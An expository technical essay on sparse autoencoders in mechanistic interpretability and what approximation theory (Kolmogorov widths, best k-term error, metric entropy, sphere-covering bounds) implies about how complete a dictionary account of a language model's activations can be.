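# What approximation theory says about the completeness limits of sparse dictionary interpretability

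## What would a complete dictionary account of a model be?

Sparse dictionary learning is one of the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. A running network produces long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a reader. The method rewrites each list as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary learned from examples, and researchers hope that each entry stands for something a person can recognise. Approximation theory, a branch of mathematics, studies how closely sums of simple pieces can match complicated objects, and sums of a few dictionary entries are one of its standard subjects. Its theorems therefore bear on whether such a dictionary could ever account for everything in a model, a question that interpretability researchers have approached mostly by experiment.

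### Concepts as directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token is represented by a vector of d numbers called the activation. The next layer computes new activations from these, and the last layer turns them into probabilities for the next token. Much of this research relies on two of Google's open models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, where d is 2,304 and 3,584 respectively.

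Reading an activation one number at a time does not get far. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron, which is a single coordinate of the activation they studied, that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Most work on dictionaries starts instead from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, usually a slanted one that involves many neurons at once. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, split the hypothesis into two claims. One is that an activation decomposes into features that make sense independently of each other. The other is that each feature has a fixed direction $w_j$, so that the activation is a weighted sum

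$$x \approx \sum_j c_j\, w_j ,$$

where $c_j$ is the strength of feature j on the current token. Only this last step is linear. Whether a sentence is sarcastic may be a very complicated function of the text, and the hypothesis merely says that once the model has worked it out, it records the answer along a line.

The hypothesis may be too narrow. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a special case of a more general view, in which a concept such as the day of the week occupies a set of activations that can be curved, and a straight ray is the simplest case. The straight case is still enough to explain why the dictionaries are so large.

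A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plainly represents more things than its few thousand dimensions. But the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d, and Elhage and colleagues hypothesize that networks use such directions to store more features than they have dimensions, which they call superposition. Because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, the features interfere with one another. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three features in a plane, with unit directions 120° apart. If only the first is active, with strength t, then projecting the activation onto the three directions gives t, −t/2 and −t/2, and setting the negative values to zero recovers the features exactly. If all three are active with equal strength, their contributions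 cancel and the activation is zero, so no decoder can distinguish this case from one in which no feature is active.

Superposition works as long as few features are active together. Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks trained on artificial data learn to use it when features are rare. For large models it remains a hypothesis, and nobody knows how many features there are to find. The same paper notes that language models contain information about people with only a modest public presence, who presumably appear less than once in a million tokens. If each such person has a direction, a complete dictionary would need a large number of entries.

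### How a sparse autoencoder finds atoms

The usual tool for recovering the directions is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that researchers train on the stored activations of the model under study. It contains N directions in activation space, $a_1, \dots, a_N$, called atoms, with N much larger than d. An encoder first assigns each atom a coefficient,

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big),$$

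where $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a learned N × d matrix, b and $b_{\text{enc}}$ are learned offsets, and σ is a function that sets most of the N coefficients to zero. A decoder then adds up the atoms that remain:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i\, a_i .$$

Training adjusts all of these quantities to minimise a loss with two parts,

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i| ,$$

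averaged over many activations. The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises large coefficients, which pushes small ones to zero, and λ sets the exchange rate between the two. (The atoms need a fixed length. Otherwise the SAE could escape the penalty by shrinking its coefficients and lengthening its atoms.) In this version σ is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The TopK variant drops the penalty and simply keeps the k largest coefficients, so that exactly k atoms are active. JumpReLU, a third design, zeroes every coefficient below a learned threshold, and k then varies from token to token.

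The encoder chooses atoms in one pass, without searching over combinations of them. Bricken and colleagues preferred it to stronger algorithms partly because it scales to billions of activations. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the model itself cannot access.

Their model had a single layer with 512 neurons, and their largest dictionary for it had 131,072 atoms. Within a year, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) had applied the method to a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million atoms on its middle layer. On average, fewer than 300 atoms were active per token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance of the activations. Some atoms corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge, errors in code, and deception. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the paper reporting this work,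 states that its set of features is incomplete. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the atoms never became active in a sample of ten million tokens.

### Three levels of completeness

A complete list of features would matter for safety because safety questions are often about absence, such as whether a model has no mechanism for deceiving its users. Finding an atom for deception only supports a claim that something is present. Elhage and colleagues argued that a way to enumerate every feature would give researchers a "universal quantifier" over the units of a network's computation. They argued that researchers could then begin to make the case that certain kinds of circuit do not exist, and could hope to catch the "unknown unknowns" that nobody thought to test for. An auditor would need something like this to claim that nothing was overlooked.

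They added that such a list would fully cover the network's behaviour "in a sense", and there are at least three senses to separate.

1. **Reconstruction.** For every activation that the model can produce, at every layer, some k atoms add up to it within a relative error ε.
2. **Function.** For every layer, a rule stated in terms of atoms gives the layer's output from its input.
3. **Behaviour.** The account predicts what the model will do on any input, including inputs that nobody has tried.

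A dictionary could describe every activation perfectly, which is the first level, without explaining the computation that produces them, which is the second. Similarly, a full record of a calculation's intermediate results does not give the method. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make the distinction precise by writing several kinds of dictionary model as one optimisation problem, with the same encoder and decoder but different targets. An SAE has to reconstruct the activation it receives, whereas a transcoder has to predict a later one and so must imitate the computation in between.

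The third level is harder to define. Exact rules for every layer would in principle be enough, since one could chain them together and run the result, but the model's weights already provide such rules, and few people would accept a copy of the weights as an explanation. Shi and colleagues give a better criterion in their six-step scale for claims about features. Its top grade, mechanistic faithfulness, requires an account to predict how changes it was not fitted to would affect the model's internals and behaviour. They place functional substitution two grades lower, because a substitute can preserve a model's behaviour without reproducing the computation behind it.

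None of the three levels requires that anyone understand the atoms, so a dictionary could be complete even if no one could interpret it. Bricken and colleagues wanted a good decomposition to show when each atom is active, what it does downstream, and how much of the layer's function the atoms cover together. Completeness concerns only the last of these.

### What the common measures test

The most common measure is the unexplained share, the squared error divided by the squared length of the activation:

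$$\varepsilon^2 = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\lVert x \rVert^2}.$$

*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) uses this form. Others divide by the error of always guessing the average activation. When that average is far from zero, a dictionary that had learned only the average would score well on the first version but fail completely on the second. Both versions measure the first level only in part, because published figures are averages over tokens, while the definition covers *every* activation. An average error of 5% could mean a 5% error on every token or total failure on one token in twenty.

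The unexplained share also weights errors in all directions equally, although the model is more sensitive to some directions than others. Zaher and colleagues note that some small changes to an activation have no effect on the model's predictions, while others can change them substantially. Researchers therefore commonly use a second measure, the loss after substitution. They run the model on ordinary text, replace the activation at one layer with its reconstruction, let the remaining layers run as usual, and record how much worse the model predicts the next token.

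The raw increase is hard to interpret, so many papers rescale it. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives the usual formula for "loss recovered",

$$1 - \frac{L_{\text{sub}} - L_{\text{orig}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{orig}}},$$

where $L_{\text{orig}}$ is the loss of the untouched model, $L_{\text{sub}}$ the loss with the reconstruction in place, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ the loss when zeros replace the activation. Perfect reconstruction scores 100%. The trouble is that zeros wreck a model so thoroughly that almost anything looks good beside them. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained a dictionary of 16 million atoms on OpenAI's GPT-4 and obtained 98.2% on this scale. They also asked how much training compute a model would need to reach the same loss from scratch, and the answer was 10% of what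 GPT-4 had used. Both numbers describe the same dictionary. The second seems to me­asure the damage far more honestly.

For an SAE, the loss after substitution measures the first level, with each reconstruction error weighted by its effect on the model's output. The original later layers still do all the computing, so a good score shows that the reconstruction kept the information those layers use. The loss bears on the second level only when researchers replace a layer's computation with a sparse imitation of it. A low loss on ordinary text is necessary for the third level but is weak evidence of it, because a behaviour that one prompt in ten million triggers barely changes the average.

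The unexplained share and the increase in loss don't always move together. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries at three places in each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The unexplained share was roughly the same at all three, but the increase in loss was consistently higher for the residual stream, the channel through which earlier layers pass their results to all later ones. Their explanation is that an error in one component's output is a small error in the stream, while an error in the stream itself affects everything downstream. Gao and colleagues found a clean power law linking squared error to the increase in loss when they varied N and held k fixed, but it broke when they changed k after training. Squared error, which is easier to compute, can therefore stand in for the increase in loss within one family of dictionaries, but it is less safe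 to use it that way across families.

### Two complete dictionaries that explain nothing

Completeness at the first level is easy to achieve on its own. Any d linearly independent atoms, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, can be combined to give every vector in the space exactly. (If coefficients cannot be negative, as in most SAEs, adding the opposite of each atom gives the same result.) The benchmark *SAEBench* (2025) includes such a dictionary for comparison. Its atoms are all the components from principal component analysis, a standard method that finds perpendicular directions ordered by how much the data vary along them. Reconstruction is perfect, and about d atoms are active. The neurons, which sparse dictionaries were meant to replace, are another dictionary of this type.

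At the other extreme, a dictionary could have an atom beside every possible activation, so that one active atom is always enough. An atom at angle θ from the activation, scaled to the best length, leaves an unexplained share of sin²θ, so keeping that share to 1% requires an atom within 5.7° of every direction. This takes 32 atoms in a plane and at least 399 in three dimensions, and the number grows exponentially with d. In a footnote, Gao and colleagues call the limit of this construction, an infinitely wide dictionary with k = 1, "completely structure-less and uninteresting". In another, they observe that an infinitely wide TopK autoencoder with their initialization is optimal before training begins, so good reconstruction in that limit doesn't show that anything has been learned.

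Something similar may happen at ordinary sizes. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

A finite version of the second construction is a lookup table. Lieberum and colleagues trained their smallest dictionaries on 4 billion tokens. A table with one atom for each token's activation would reproduce all the activations without error, but it would be no shorter than the data.

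| Dictionary | Atoms N | Active atoms k | Unexplained share ε² |
|---|---|---|---|
| All principal components | d | about d | 0 |
| Largest for Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million | under 300 on average | at most 0.35 |
| One atom per training activation | 4 billion | 1 | 0, on those activations only |

The first dictionary in the table is not sparse, and the last is too unwieldy to use. A trained SAE lies between them and leaves out part of the activations, which *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) calls "dark matter". A claim that dictionaries can or cannot account for a model's activations is therefore too vague to be true or false until it specifies the number of atoms N, the number k active at a time, the error ε, and the set of activations. The set matters as much as N and k, because activations that fill the space in every direction need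 a much larger N or k to reach the same error than activations confined to a thin part of it. In approximation theory, the smallest errors possible under such limits are called Kolmogorov widths and best n-term errors.

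## What do Kolmogorov widths and n-term approximation measure?

A width takes a set of points and gives the error at its worst point when the approximation has to obey some restriction. Here the set, A, contains the activations that a model can produce at one layer. The simplest restriction allows a single subspace for all of them, and the one that matters for SAEs allows a fresh choice of k atoms for each. (Most papers write widths with the letter d, which already stands for the dimension of the activation, so the formulas below use w.)

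### One subspace for every activation

Suppose that one flat subspace L of dimension n has to serve for the whole set. The closest point to x within L is its projection, written $P_L x$, and the length of what the projection leaves out is the distance dist(x, L). With L ranging over all subspaces of dimension n, the Kolmogorov width is

$$w_n(A) = \inf_{L}\ \Big( \sup_{x \in A}\ \lVert x - P_L x \rVert \Big).$$

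Read from right to left, the formula takes the error at one activation, then the largest such error over the set (sup), then the smallest value of that largest error over all n-dimensional subspaces (inf). If the width is 0.1 at n = 50, some 50-dimensional subspace passes within 0.1 of every activation, and none achieves a smaller bound. *On the Entropy Numbers and the Kolmogorov Widths* (Petrova and Wojtaszczyk, 2022) points out that knowing the width does not provide a way to find that subspace. Principal component analysis solves an easier problem, since it minimises the average squared error instead of the largest error.

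A single subspace can approximate even a very simple family of functions badly. One example is the family of functions on the interval from 0 to 1 that equal 1 up to t and 0 after it. Each function is like an activation with a huge number of coordinates, of which the first fraction t are on and the rest are off. The number t determines the function, so the family's intrinsic dimension m, the number of independent ways a point can move within the set, is 1.

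To find the subspace with the least average error, arrange the family as a table with a row for each position and a column for each t. A theorem of Erhard Schmidt, which Temlyakov (2026) recalls in *Nonlinear approximation with adaptive dictionaries*, shows that the best approximation keeps the largest singular values of the table. These measure how much of it each successive direction accounts for. For the step functions the j-th singular value is 2/((2j − 1)π). After n directions, the average squared error divided by the average squared length is therefore

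$$\frac{8}{\pi^2}\sum_{j>n}\frac{1}{(2j-1)^2} \approx \frac{2}{\pi^2 n} \approx \frac{0.2}{n}.$$

The first direction accounts for 81%, and the first ten leave 2% unaccounted for. Reaching 99% takes about 20 directions and reaching 99.9% takes about 200, even though one number specifies each member of the family.

The worst case behaves in the same way. Ettinger, Sarig and Yomdin, in *Linear versus Non-linear Acquisition of Step-Functions*, prove that

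$$\frac{1}{4\sqrt{n}} \;\le\; w_n \;\le\; \frac{2}{\pi\sqrt{n-1}},$$

so the squared error again falls like 1/n. The upper bound comes from ordinary Fourier series, which means that no cleverer subspace can gain more than a constant factor. The lower bound rests on the shape of the curve that the functions trace out as t moves. Moving the jump from t to a later point adds a block between the two, and blocks over intervals that do not overlap are perpendicular, so the curve keeps turning into new dimensions. Now cut the interval into 2n equal pieces. Their blocks are 2n perpendicular vectors of length 1/√(2n). An n-dimensional subspace has room for only half of them, so it misses at least one by 1/(2√n) or more. Each block is the difference of two step functions, and the subspace must therefore miss one of those two by at least half that distance.

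Engineers meet the same obstacle when they try to compress simulations. *Nonlinear model reduction for transport-dominated problems* (Hesthaven, Peherstorfer and Unger, 2026) surveys work on this obstacle, known as the Kolmogorov barrier. For some problems in which heat or a chemical spreads out smoothly, the error of the best n-dimensional subspace falls exponentially with n. For problems with a travelling front or wave, researchers have proved lower bounds on this error of order 1/√n, even though few parameters describe the solutions. A set can be smooth and low-dimensional but still too strongly curved to lie near any small flat subspace. *Lipschitz widths* (2021) gives a related example in which a block slides along a line. When the error is measured by area, the Kolmogorov width falls like 1/n, while the error of approximation by suitably curved surfaces falls exponentially.

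In a d-dimensional activation space, the slow decline ends by n = d, where the Kolmogorov width is zero. An SAE has more than d atoms, and they normally span the whole space. The width therefore puts no lower limit on the SAE's error, and any lower limit must come from sparsity.

### A fresh choice of atoms for each activation

For a dictionary D with atoms $a_1, \dots, a_N$, the best k-term error of an activation x is

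$$E_k(x, D) = \inf_{|S| = k}\ \inf_{c}\ \Big\lVert x - \sum_{i \in S} c_i\, a_i \Big\rVert .$$

For a given point, $E_k$ is the smallest approximation error over every set S of k atoms and every choice of their coefficients. The error for the whole set A is the largest value of $E_k$ over its members. Byrenheid, Hübner and Weimar (2022), in *Rate-optimal sparse approximation of compact break-of-scale embeddings*, compare this with a second quantity, for which the k atoms must be chosen before the point is known. Atoms fixed in advance span a single subspace, whereas choosing them separately for each point gives a large collection of subspaces, and the sum of two k-term approximations may then need up to 2k atoms.

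The step functions show how much this freedom can help. A dictionary of blocks over each half of the interval, each quarter, each eighth and so on down to pieces of length 1/128 has 254 atoms. To approximate the step that ends at t = 0.7, we write 0.7 as 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/128 plus a remainder. The first three blocks cover the interval up to 0.6875 and leave an unexplained share of 1.8%. Adding the fourth reduces that share to 0.7%. Approximating any step this way takes at most seven blocks, about three and a half on average, and leaves an average unexplained share of about 0.8%. A single subspace needs about 26 dimensions to do as well.

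Ettinger and colleagues analyse this construction and find that the error shrinks exponentially with the number of active blocks. They also point out that the active blocks change abruptly as t varies, and that together the functions in the family use every piece at the finest scale. So although each function has a short description, the dictionary still spans as many dimensions as the Kolmogorov width requires.

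The gain from choosing the terms separately for each function depends on the dictionary. If the atoms are Fourier waves, this choice improves the error for step functions by at most a constant factor, and the error stays of order 1/√k. The survey *Hyperbolic Cross Approximation* (Dũng, Temlyakov and Ullrich, 2017) reports that for some classes of smooth functions, choosing the terms this way gives a substantially better rate than a subspace fixed in advance, while for others it gives the same rate.

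An SAE's error cannot be lower than the best k-term error of its own dictionary, and it will usually be higher, because finding the best set of atoms is hard in general and the encoder has to pick them in one pass. When the atoms are mutually perpendicular, keeping the k largest coefficients gives the best approximation. When they overlap, as they must if N exceeds d, that rule still gives a k-term approximation, but not always the best one, as Kutyniok, Lemvig and Lim (2018) explain in *Shearlets and Optimally Sparse Approximations*.

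### What any dictionary of a given size must leave out

The best k-term error belongs to one particular dictionary. To learn whether *any* dictionary could do better, one needs a quantity that does not depend on the atoms. Vladimir Temlyakov, a specialist in approximation theory, introduced one for this purpose, and Temlyakov (2018), in *An inequality for the entropy numbers and its application*, defines it as follows. Allow M subspaces of dimension k instead of one, and let each point use whichever is closest:

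$$w_k(A, M) = \inf_{L_1, \dots, L_M}\ \sup_{x \in A}\ \min_{1 \le j \le M} \operatorname{dist}(x, L_j).$$

This is the nonlinear width. With M = 1 it is the Kolmogorov width again, and it can only shrink as M grows.

A dictionary of N atoms contains "N choose k" sets of k atoms, and each set spans a subspace of dimension at most k. Approximation with k active atoms is therefore a special case of choosing among that many subspaces, which gives

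$$\sup_{x \in A} \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert \;\ge\; \sup_{x \in A} E_k(x, D) \;\ge\; w_k\!\left(A, \tbinom{N}{k}\right).$$

The SAE's offset b shifts all its subspaces together, so A here means the activations after subtracting b. If the number of active atoms varies between tokens, k is the largest number allowed. Zaher and colleagues note that the ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU designs share a sparse linear form, so the inequality covers all three.

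Most SAEs also rule out negative coefficients, so k atoms can then reach only a wedge of the subspace they span. For two perpendicular atoms the wedge is a quarter of the plane, and for k perpendicular atoms it is 1/2^k of the subspace. Restricting the reachable points cannot reduce the approximation error, so every lower bound on the error for unrestricted coefficients also holds for non-negative ones.

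The number of subspaces is about 10^146 when N = 16,384, one of the dictionary sizes in the study by Zaher and colleagues, and k = 50, the sparsity at which they compare layers. These subspaces share atoms, so N directions determine all of them. Most of the combinations may be useless for the data in question.

For this reason the lower bound can be very loose. Ettinger and colleagues show that the nonlinear width of the step functions is of order 1/√(Mk), so a hundred one-dimensional subspaces do about as well as one subspace of a hundred dimensions. The dictionary of 254 blocks with seven active offers about 10^13 subspaces, and their proof gives a lower bound of about 3 × 10⁻⁸ on its error. Yet no combination of these blocks, with any number active, comes within 0.04 of a step that ends in the middle of one of the finest pieces. The bound is valid, but here it understates the error by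 a factor of more than a million. A low nonlinear width is therefore no evidence that a good dictionary exists, although a high one proves that no dictionary of that size and sparsity can succeed.

### A circle with one or two active atoms

The circle is the simplest curved set, and we can work out its errors by hand. It has intrinsic dimension m = 1, like the step functions. But it lies in a plane, so its span dimension is only p = 2, where p is the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the set.

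Place N atoms at equal angles around a circle of radius 1 and allow one of them to be active. A point at angle θ from its nearest atom has an unexplained share of sin²θ, and θ never exceeds π/N, half the gap between neighbours. Averaging over the circle gives

$$\frac{N}{\pi}\int_0^{\pi/N} \sin^2\theta \, d\theta \;\approx\; \frac{\pi^2}{3N^2},$$

where the approximation replaces sin θ by θ and is good once N is about 8 or more.

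| Atoms N | Active atoms k | Average unexplained share | Worst unexplained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 29% | 75% |
| 8 | 1 | 5% | 15% |
| 24 | 1 | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

With one active atom, the error falls steadily as the dictionary grows but never reaches zero. If coefficients could be negative, each atom could also approximate the point opposite it, and N well-placed atoms would leave a quarter as much error.

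With two active atoms, a dictionary of three atoms at 120° to each other can represent every point of the circle exactly, because each point is a non-negative combination of the two neighbouring atoms it lies between. The circle's curvature does not prevent this, since two active atoms can span the plane that contains it. No finite dictionary can represent all the step functions exactly, because no finite-dimensional subspace contains them. Both sets have intrinsic dimension m = 1, so m alone does not determine how many active atoms a set needs. That number also depends on the dimension of the set's span and on how the set fills it.

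Eight atoms leave an average error of 5%, but the error is three times as large at the worst points, which lie halfway between two atoms. Widths measure this worst-case error, so a theorem about them does not automatically apply to the average errors that researchers publish for SAEs.

### Why the search needs a limit

All the bounds so far depend on N and disappear if N can be infinite, because an infinite list of atoms can come arbitrarily close to every point in the space. Grohs, Keiper and colleagues (2018), in *Cartoon Approximation with α-Curvelets*, note that one active atom from such a dense dictionary can make the error arbitrarily small. This is the limiting case of the dictionary with an atom beside every possible activation. Nobody could use it, because finding or even naming the right atom would take unlimited information.

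The usual remedy is polynomial depth search, an idea of the statistician David Donoho. One lists the atoms in a fixed order and chooses a polynomial q in advance. An approximation with k terms may then use only the first q(k) atoms. If q(k) is k³, an approximation with ten terms must draw them from the first 1,000 atoms, and one with twenty terms from the first 8,000. The list may still be infinite, but later atoms become available only as k grows.

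Under this rule one can prove lower bounds that hold for every dictionary. Grohs and colleagues give the argument, which works by counting bits:

1. Naming k atoms among the first q(k) takes k log₂ q(k) bits. Since q is a polynomial, this is at most a constant times k log k, and storing suitably rounded coefficients costs a similar amount.
2. Suppose that the set contains every combination of r perpendicular pieces, each of which is either present or absent. Specifying one combination takes r bits.
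3. If the description of the approximation has fewer than r/3 bits, it cannot distinguish all the combinations. For at least one of them, decoding gets a fixed fraction of the r pieces wrong.
4. Each wrong piece adds its squared length to the squared error, so the total error cannot be small.

The argument holds whatever the atoms look like, so better training cannot remove the limit. For some sets, the limit is nearly exact. Kutyniok and colleagues apply the argument to idealised images of two smooth regions separated by a smooth boundary. For these images, no dictionary can make the squared error fall faster than k⁻², up to logarithmic factors. Fourier waves reach only k^(−1/2) and ordinary wavelets k⁻¹, but shearlets, which are elongated atoms at many orientations, attain the limit up to logarithmic factors.

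The dictionary of blocks for step functions breaks the rule. As Ettinger and colleagues remark, each further active block comes from a finer level, and the levels double in size, so the search depth grows exponentially with k. If only the first k³ blocks were available, the finest would have a length of order 1/k³ and the squared error would fall no faster than that, so the exponential accuracy depends on the dictionary growing exponentially.

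A trained SAE has a finite N, which limits the search. Search depth matters when someone extrapolates from trained dictionaries to much larger ones. If k stays fixed while N grows without limit, the polynomial limit on search depth no longer holds, and in a finite-dimensional space the best possible error on any bounded set goes to zero even with k = 1. A claim that no dictionary could do better than some error at a fixed k must therefore assume a limit on N or on how the atoms are found.

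Recent work by Temlyakov restricts the atoms differently. Schmidt's theorem approximates a table by sums of products of freely chosen functions, whereas Temlyakov requires one factor in each product to be a row of the table. He calls the result an adaptive dictionary. If the rows are coordinates and the columns are activations, this amounts to reconstructing every activation from the values of a few selected coordinates. For tables that vary continuously, he proves that the worst-entry error with n rows is at most a constant times √n times the error with slightly fewer free products, and that the factor √n cannot be improved in general. This bounds the extra error from using a model's own coordinates instead of learned directions. However, the dictionary adapts to the table as a whole and not to each activation, so the result concerns a single subspace and does not carry over directly to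 sparse codes.

### Counting bits

Counting bits works for sets as well as for dictionaries. Cover A with balls of radius δ, using as few as possible, and call their number $C_\delta(A)$. The metric entropy is

$$H_\delta(A) = \log_2 C_\delta(A),$$

the number of bits needed to say which ball a point lies in, and so to specify the point to within δ. A circle of radius 1 needs 32 balls of radius 0.1, which makes five bits, and each halving of δ adds about one more. For the step functions each halving adds about two, because two steps whose jumps lie a distance s apart are √s apart as functions. Their entropy is about 2 log₂(1/δ).

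No method of storing the points can use fewer bits than the entropy, so it gives a common scale for comparing methods. Storing a step function to within 0.01 takes about 14 bits if one records t itself. Naming up to 14 blocks from a dictionary of 32,766 takes about 174 bits, ignoring the pattern in which they occur. A fixed subspace needs at least 625 coefficients, and if each takes log₂(1/δ) bits, as Ettinger and colleagues assume, the total is over 4,000 bits. Sparse coding comes much closer to the minimum than a fixed subspace does, but it still uses about twelve times as many bits as recording t, which takes advantage of the family having only one parameter.

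The link between entropy and widths is an inequality due to Bernd Carl. Let $e_j$ be the smallest radius at which 2^j balls cover A. For every r > 0 there is a constant C(r), which does not depend on A or n, such that

$$\max_{1 \le j \le n} j^r e_j \;\le\; C(r) \max_{1 \le j \le n} j^r w_{j-1}(A).$$

If the widths shrink like $j^{-r}$, the covering radii must shrink at least as fast. People mostly use this implication in reverse, to show that a set's widths cannot be small when the set is known to need many bits. Dũng and colleagues call such inequalities a powerful method for proving lower bounds.

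Temlyakov extended this to nonlinear widths and dictionaries. If a dictionary of N atoms achieves a best j-term error of at most $j^{-r}$ for every j up to N, then $e_j$ is at most a constant times $(\log_2(2N/j)/j)^r$. The logarithm comes from choosing atoms from a large dictionary. Making N a thousand times larger adds only about ten to it.

Petrova and Wojtaszczyk give a more direct version, which comes closest to what one needs for an SAE. Let A lie inside a ball of radius less than 1, and suppose that M subspaces of dimension k pass within δ of all its points, for some δ below 1. Pick points of A that are all more than 3δ apart. Each has an approximation within δ, so the approximations are still more than δ apart. But the relevant part of a k-dimensional subspace has room for at most $(c/\delta)^k$ such points, where c is a fixed constant. The total is therefore at most $M(c/\delta)^k$.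 Putting in the number of subspaces that a dictionary offers gives

$$\log_2 P_{3\delta}(A) \;\le\; k \log_2 \frac{eN}{k} \;+\; k \log_2 \frac{c}{\delta},$$

where $P_{3\delta}(A)$ is the largest number of points in A that are more than 3δ apart, and e ≈ 2.718. The first term on the right is the cost of naming the active atoms and the second is the cost of their coefficients. For a dictionary of 34 million atoms with 300 active, roughly the size of the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet, naming the atoms accounts for up to about 5,470 bits, or 18 per atom. If the activations contained more distinguishable points than the two terms allow, no choice of 34 million atoms could reconstruct them all to within δ.

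The inequality does not work in the other direction, so a set with low entropy can still need many dimensions. The step functions have so little entropy that, by bit counting alone, a single two-dimensional subspace might be enough for any δ, but the number of dimensions they need actually grows like 1/δ². Bit counting measures how many distinguishable points a set contains but not how the set curves, so the bound can be almost useless for a thin, strongly curved set. It works best on sets that spread out in many directions at once, and the extreme case is the whole sphere of possible activations.

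## How many dictionary entries would arbitrary activations require?

Suppose that activations had no structure at all, so that every direction in the d-dimensional space was as likely as any other. A dictionary would then have to serve the whole sphere. Mulayoff and Michaeli (2018), in *On the Minimal Overcompleteness Allowing Universal Sparse Representation*, prove upper and lower bounds on the size it would need. The two agree on how that size grows:

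$$\frac{N}{d} \approx \left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{d/k\,-\,1}.$$

Here ε is the relative error, so ε² is the unexplained share, and ≈ omits factors that grow much more slowly than the one shown. The required dictionary size depends mostly on d/k, the number of dimensions per active atom. When d/k is 5, halving ε makes the dictionary 16 times larger. For Gemma 2 2B with 50 active atoms, d/k is about 46, and halving ε makes the dictionary about 37 trillion times larger.

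### Covering a sphere with subspaces

The lower bound comes from comparing areas. Scaling a vector scales its error by the same factor, so we can assume every vector has length 1. The figures below are for d = 2,304, k = 50 and an unexplained share of 10%.

1. Any k atoms span a subspace of dimension at most k. The vectors that they reproduce well enough form a band around this subspace on the sphere. A random vector has on average only k/d = 2.2% of its squared length inside the subspace, while a vector in the band must have at least 90%.
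2. The band covers a fraction of the sphere no larger than
$$\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon^2}{k/d}\right)^{k/2}\left(\frac{\varepsilon^2}{1-k/d}\right)^{(d-k)/2},$$
which is less than 10⁻¹⁰⁷⁵.
3. A dictionary offers "N choose k" subspaces. Their bands overlap, but together they cannot cover more than the sum of their areas. A million atoms offer about 10²³⁵ subspaces, so they cover less than 10⁻⁸⁴⁰ of the sphere.
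4. To cover the whole sphere, the number of subspaces times the area of one band must be at least 1. Solving for N gives the smallest dictionary that could work.

Written out in full, the result is

$$\frac{N}{d} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{e}\left(\frac{k}{d}\right)^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{(1-k/d)^{\,d/k-1}}{1-\varepsilon^2}}\;\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{d/k-1}.$$

With the figures above, N must be at least 6 × 10²², almost two quadrillion times the size of the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. If N is instead fixed at a million, at least 56% of some vector remains unexplained, whichever atoms the dictionary contains. For comparison, d = 2,304 perpendicular atoms leave 97.8% of the worst vector unexplained, the one that overlaps equally with all of them. Going from 2,304 atoms to a million therefore reduces the worst-case error, but the reconstruction is still poor.

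Arbitrary directions require many dictionary entries even when they fill only a small part of the space. Suppose that some component of the activations varies freely in 30 dimensions and that 3 active atoms are available to represent it. Leaving only 1% unexplained then takes at least 2 × 10⁸ atoms. (The formula simplifies the areas slightly, and the exact areas raise this figure to 1.1 × 10⁹.) The number is this large almost entirely because so few atoms can be active. With 10 active atoms, the lower bound drops to about 140, and with 30, a dictionary of 30 atoms is exact.

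### A dictionary that comes close

To show that this lower bound is not as poor as the bound on the step functions, Mulayoff and Michaeli construct a dictionary whose size grows with the same power of 1/ε. They divide the d coordinates into k blocks of d/k coordinates each and give every block its own N/k atoms, spread so that every direction in the block has an atom close to it. To approximate a vector, they take the best atom from each block. The blocks are perpendicular, so their squared errors add up, and if every block has a relative error of at most ε, so does the whole vector.

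This reduces the problem to covering k small spheres with caps, a well-studied problem in geometry. It also explains the exponent, because within each block a single atom has to match a direction in d/k dimensions, and the number of caps of radius ε needed to cover a sphere in that many dimensions grows like (1/ε)^(d/k − 1).

The upper and lower bounds still differ by a large factor. In the example with 30 dimensions and 3 active atoms, the construction is guaranteed to work only with about 10¹² atoms, thousands of times the lower bound. Mulayoff and Michaeli warn that their bounds may become inaccurate when k is very small compared with d. However, both bounds contain the same power of 1/ε, and this power makes the numbers so large.

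When k is a sizeable fraction of d, the necessary dictionary is much smaller. With one active atom for every five dimensions and an unexplained share of 10%, the formulas for typical vectors in high dimensions put the necessary N/d between 2.2 and 54. Mulayoff and Michaeli tested this case with d = 1,600 and random atoms. They chose the active atoms by orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy method that repeatedly adds the atom that best matches the part of the vector not yet explained. The probability of success rose steeply from nearly 0 to nearly 1 at a dictionary size between the two bounds.

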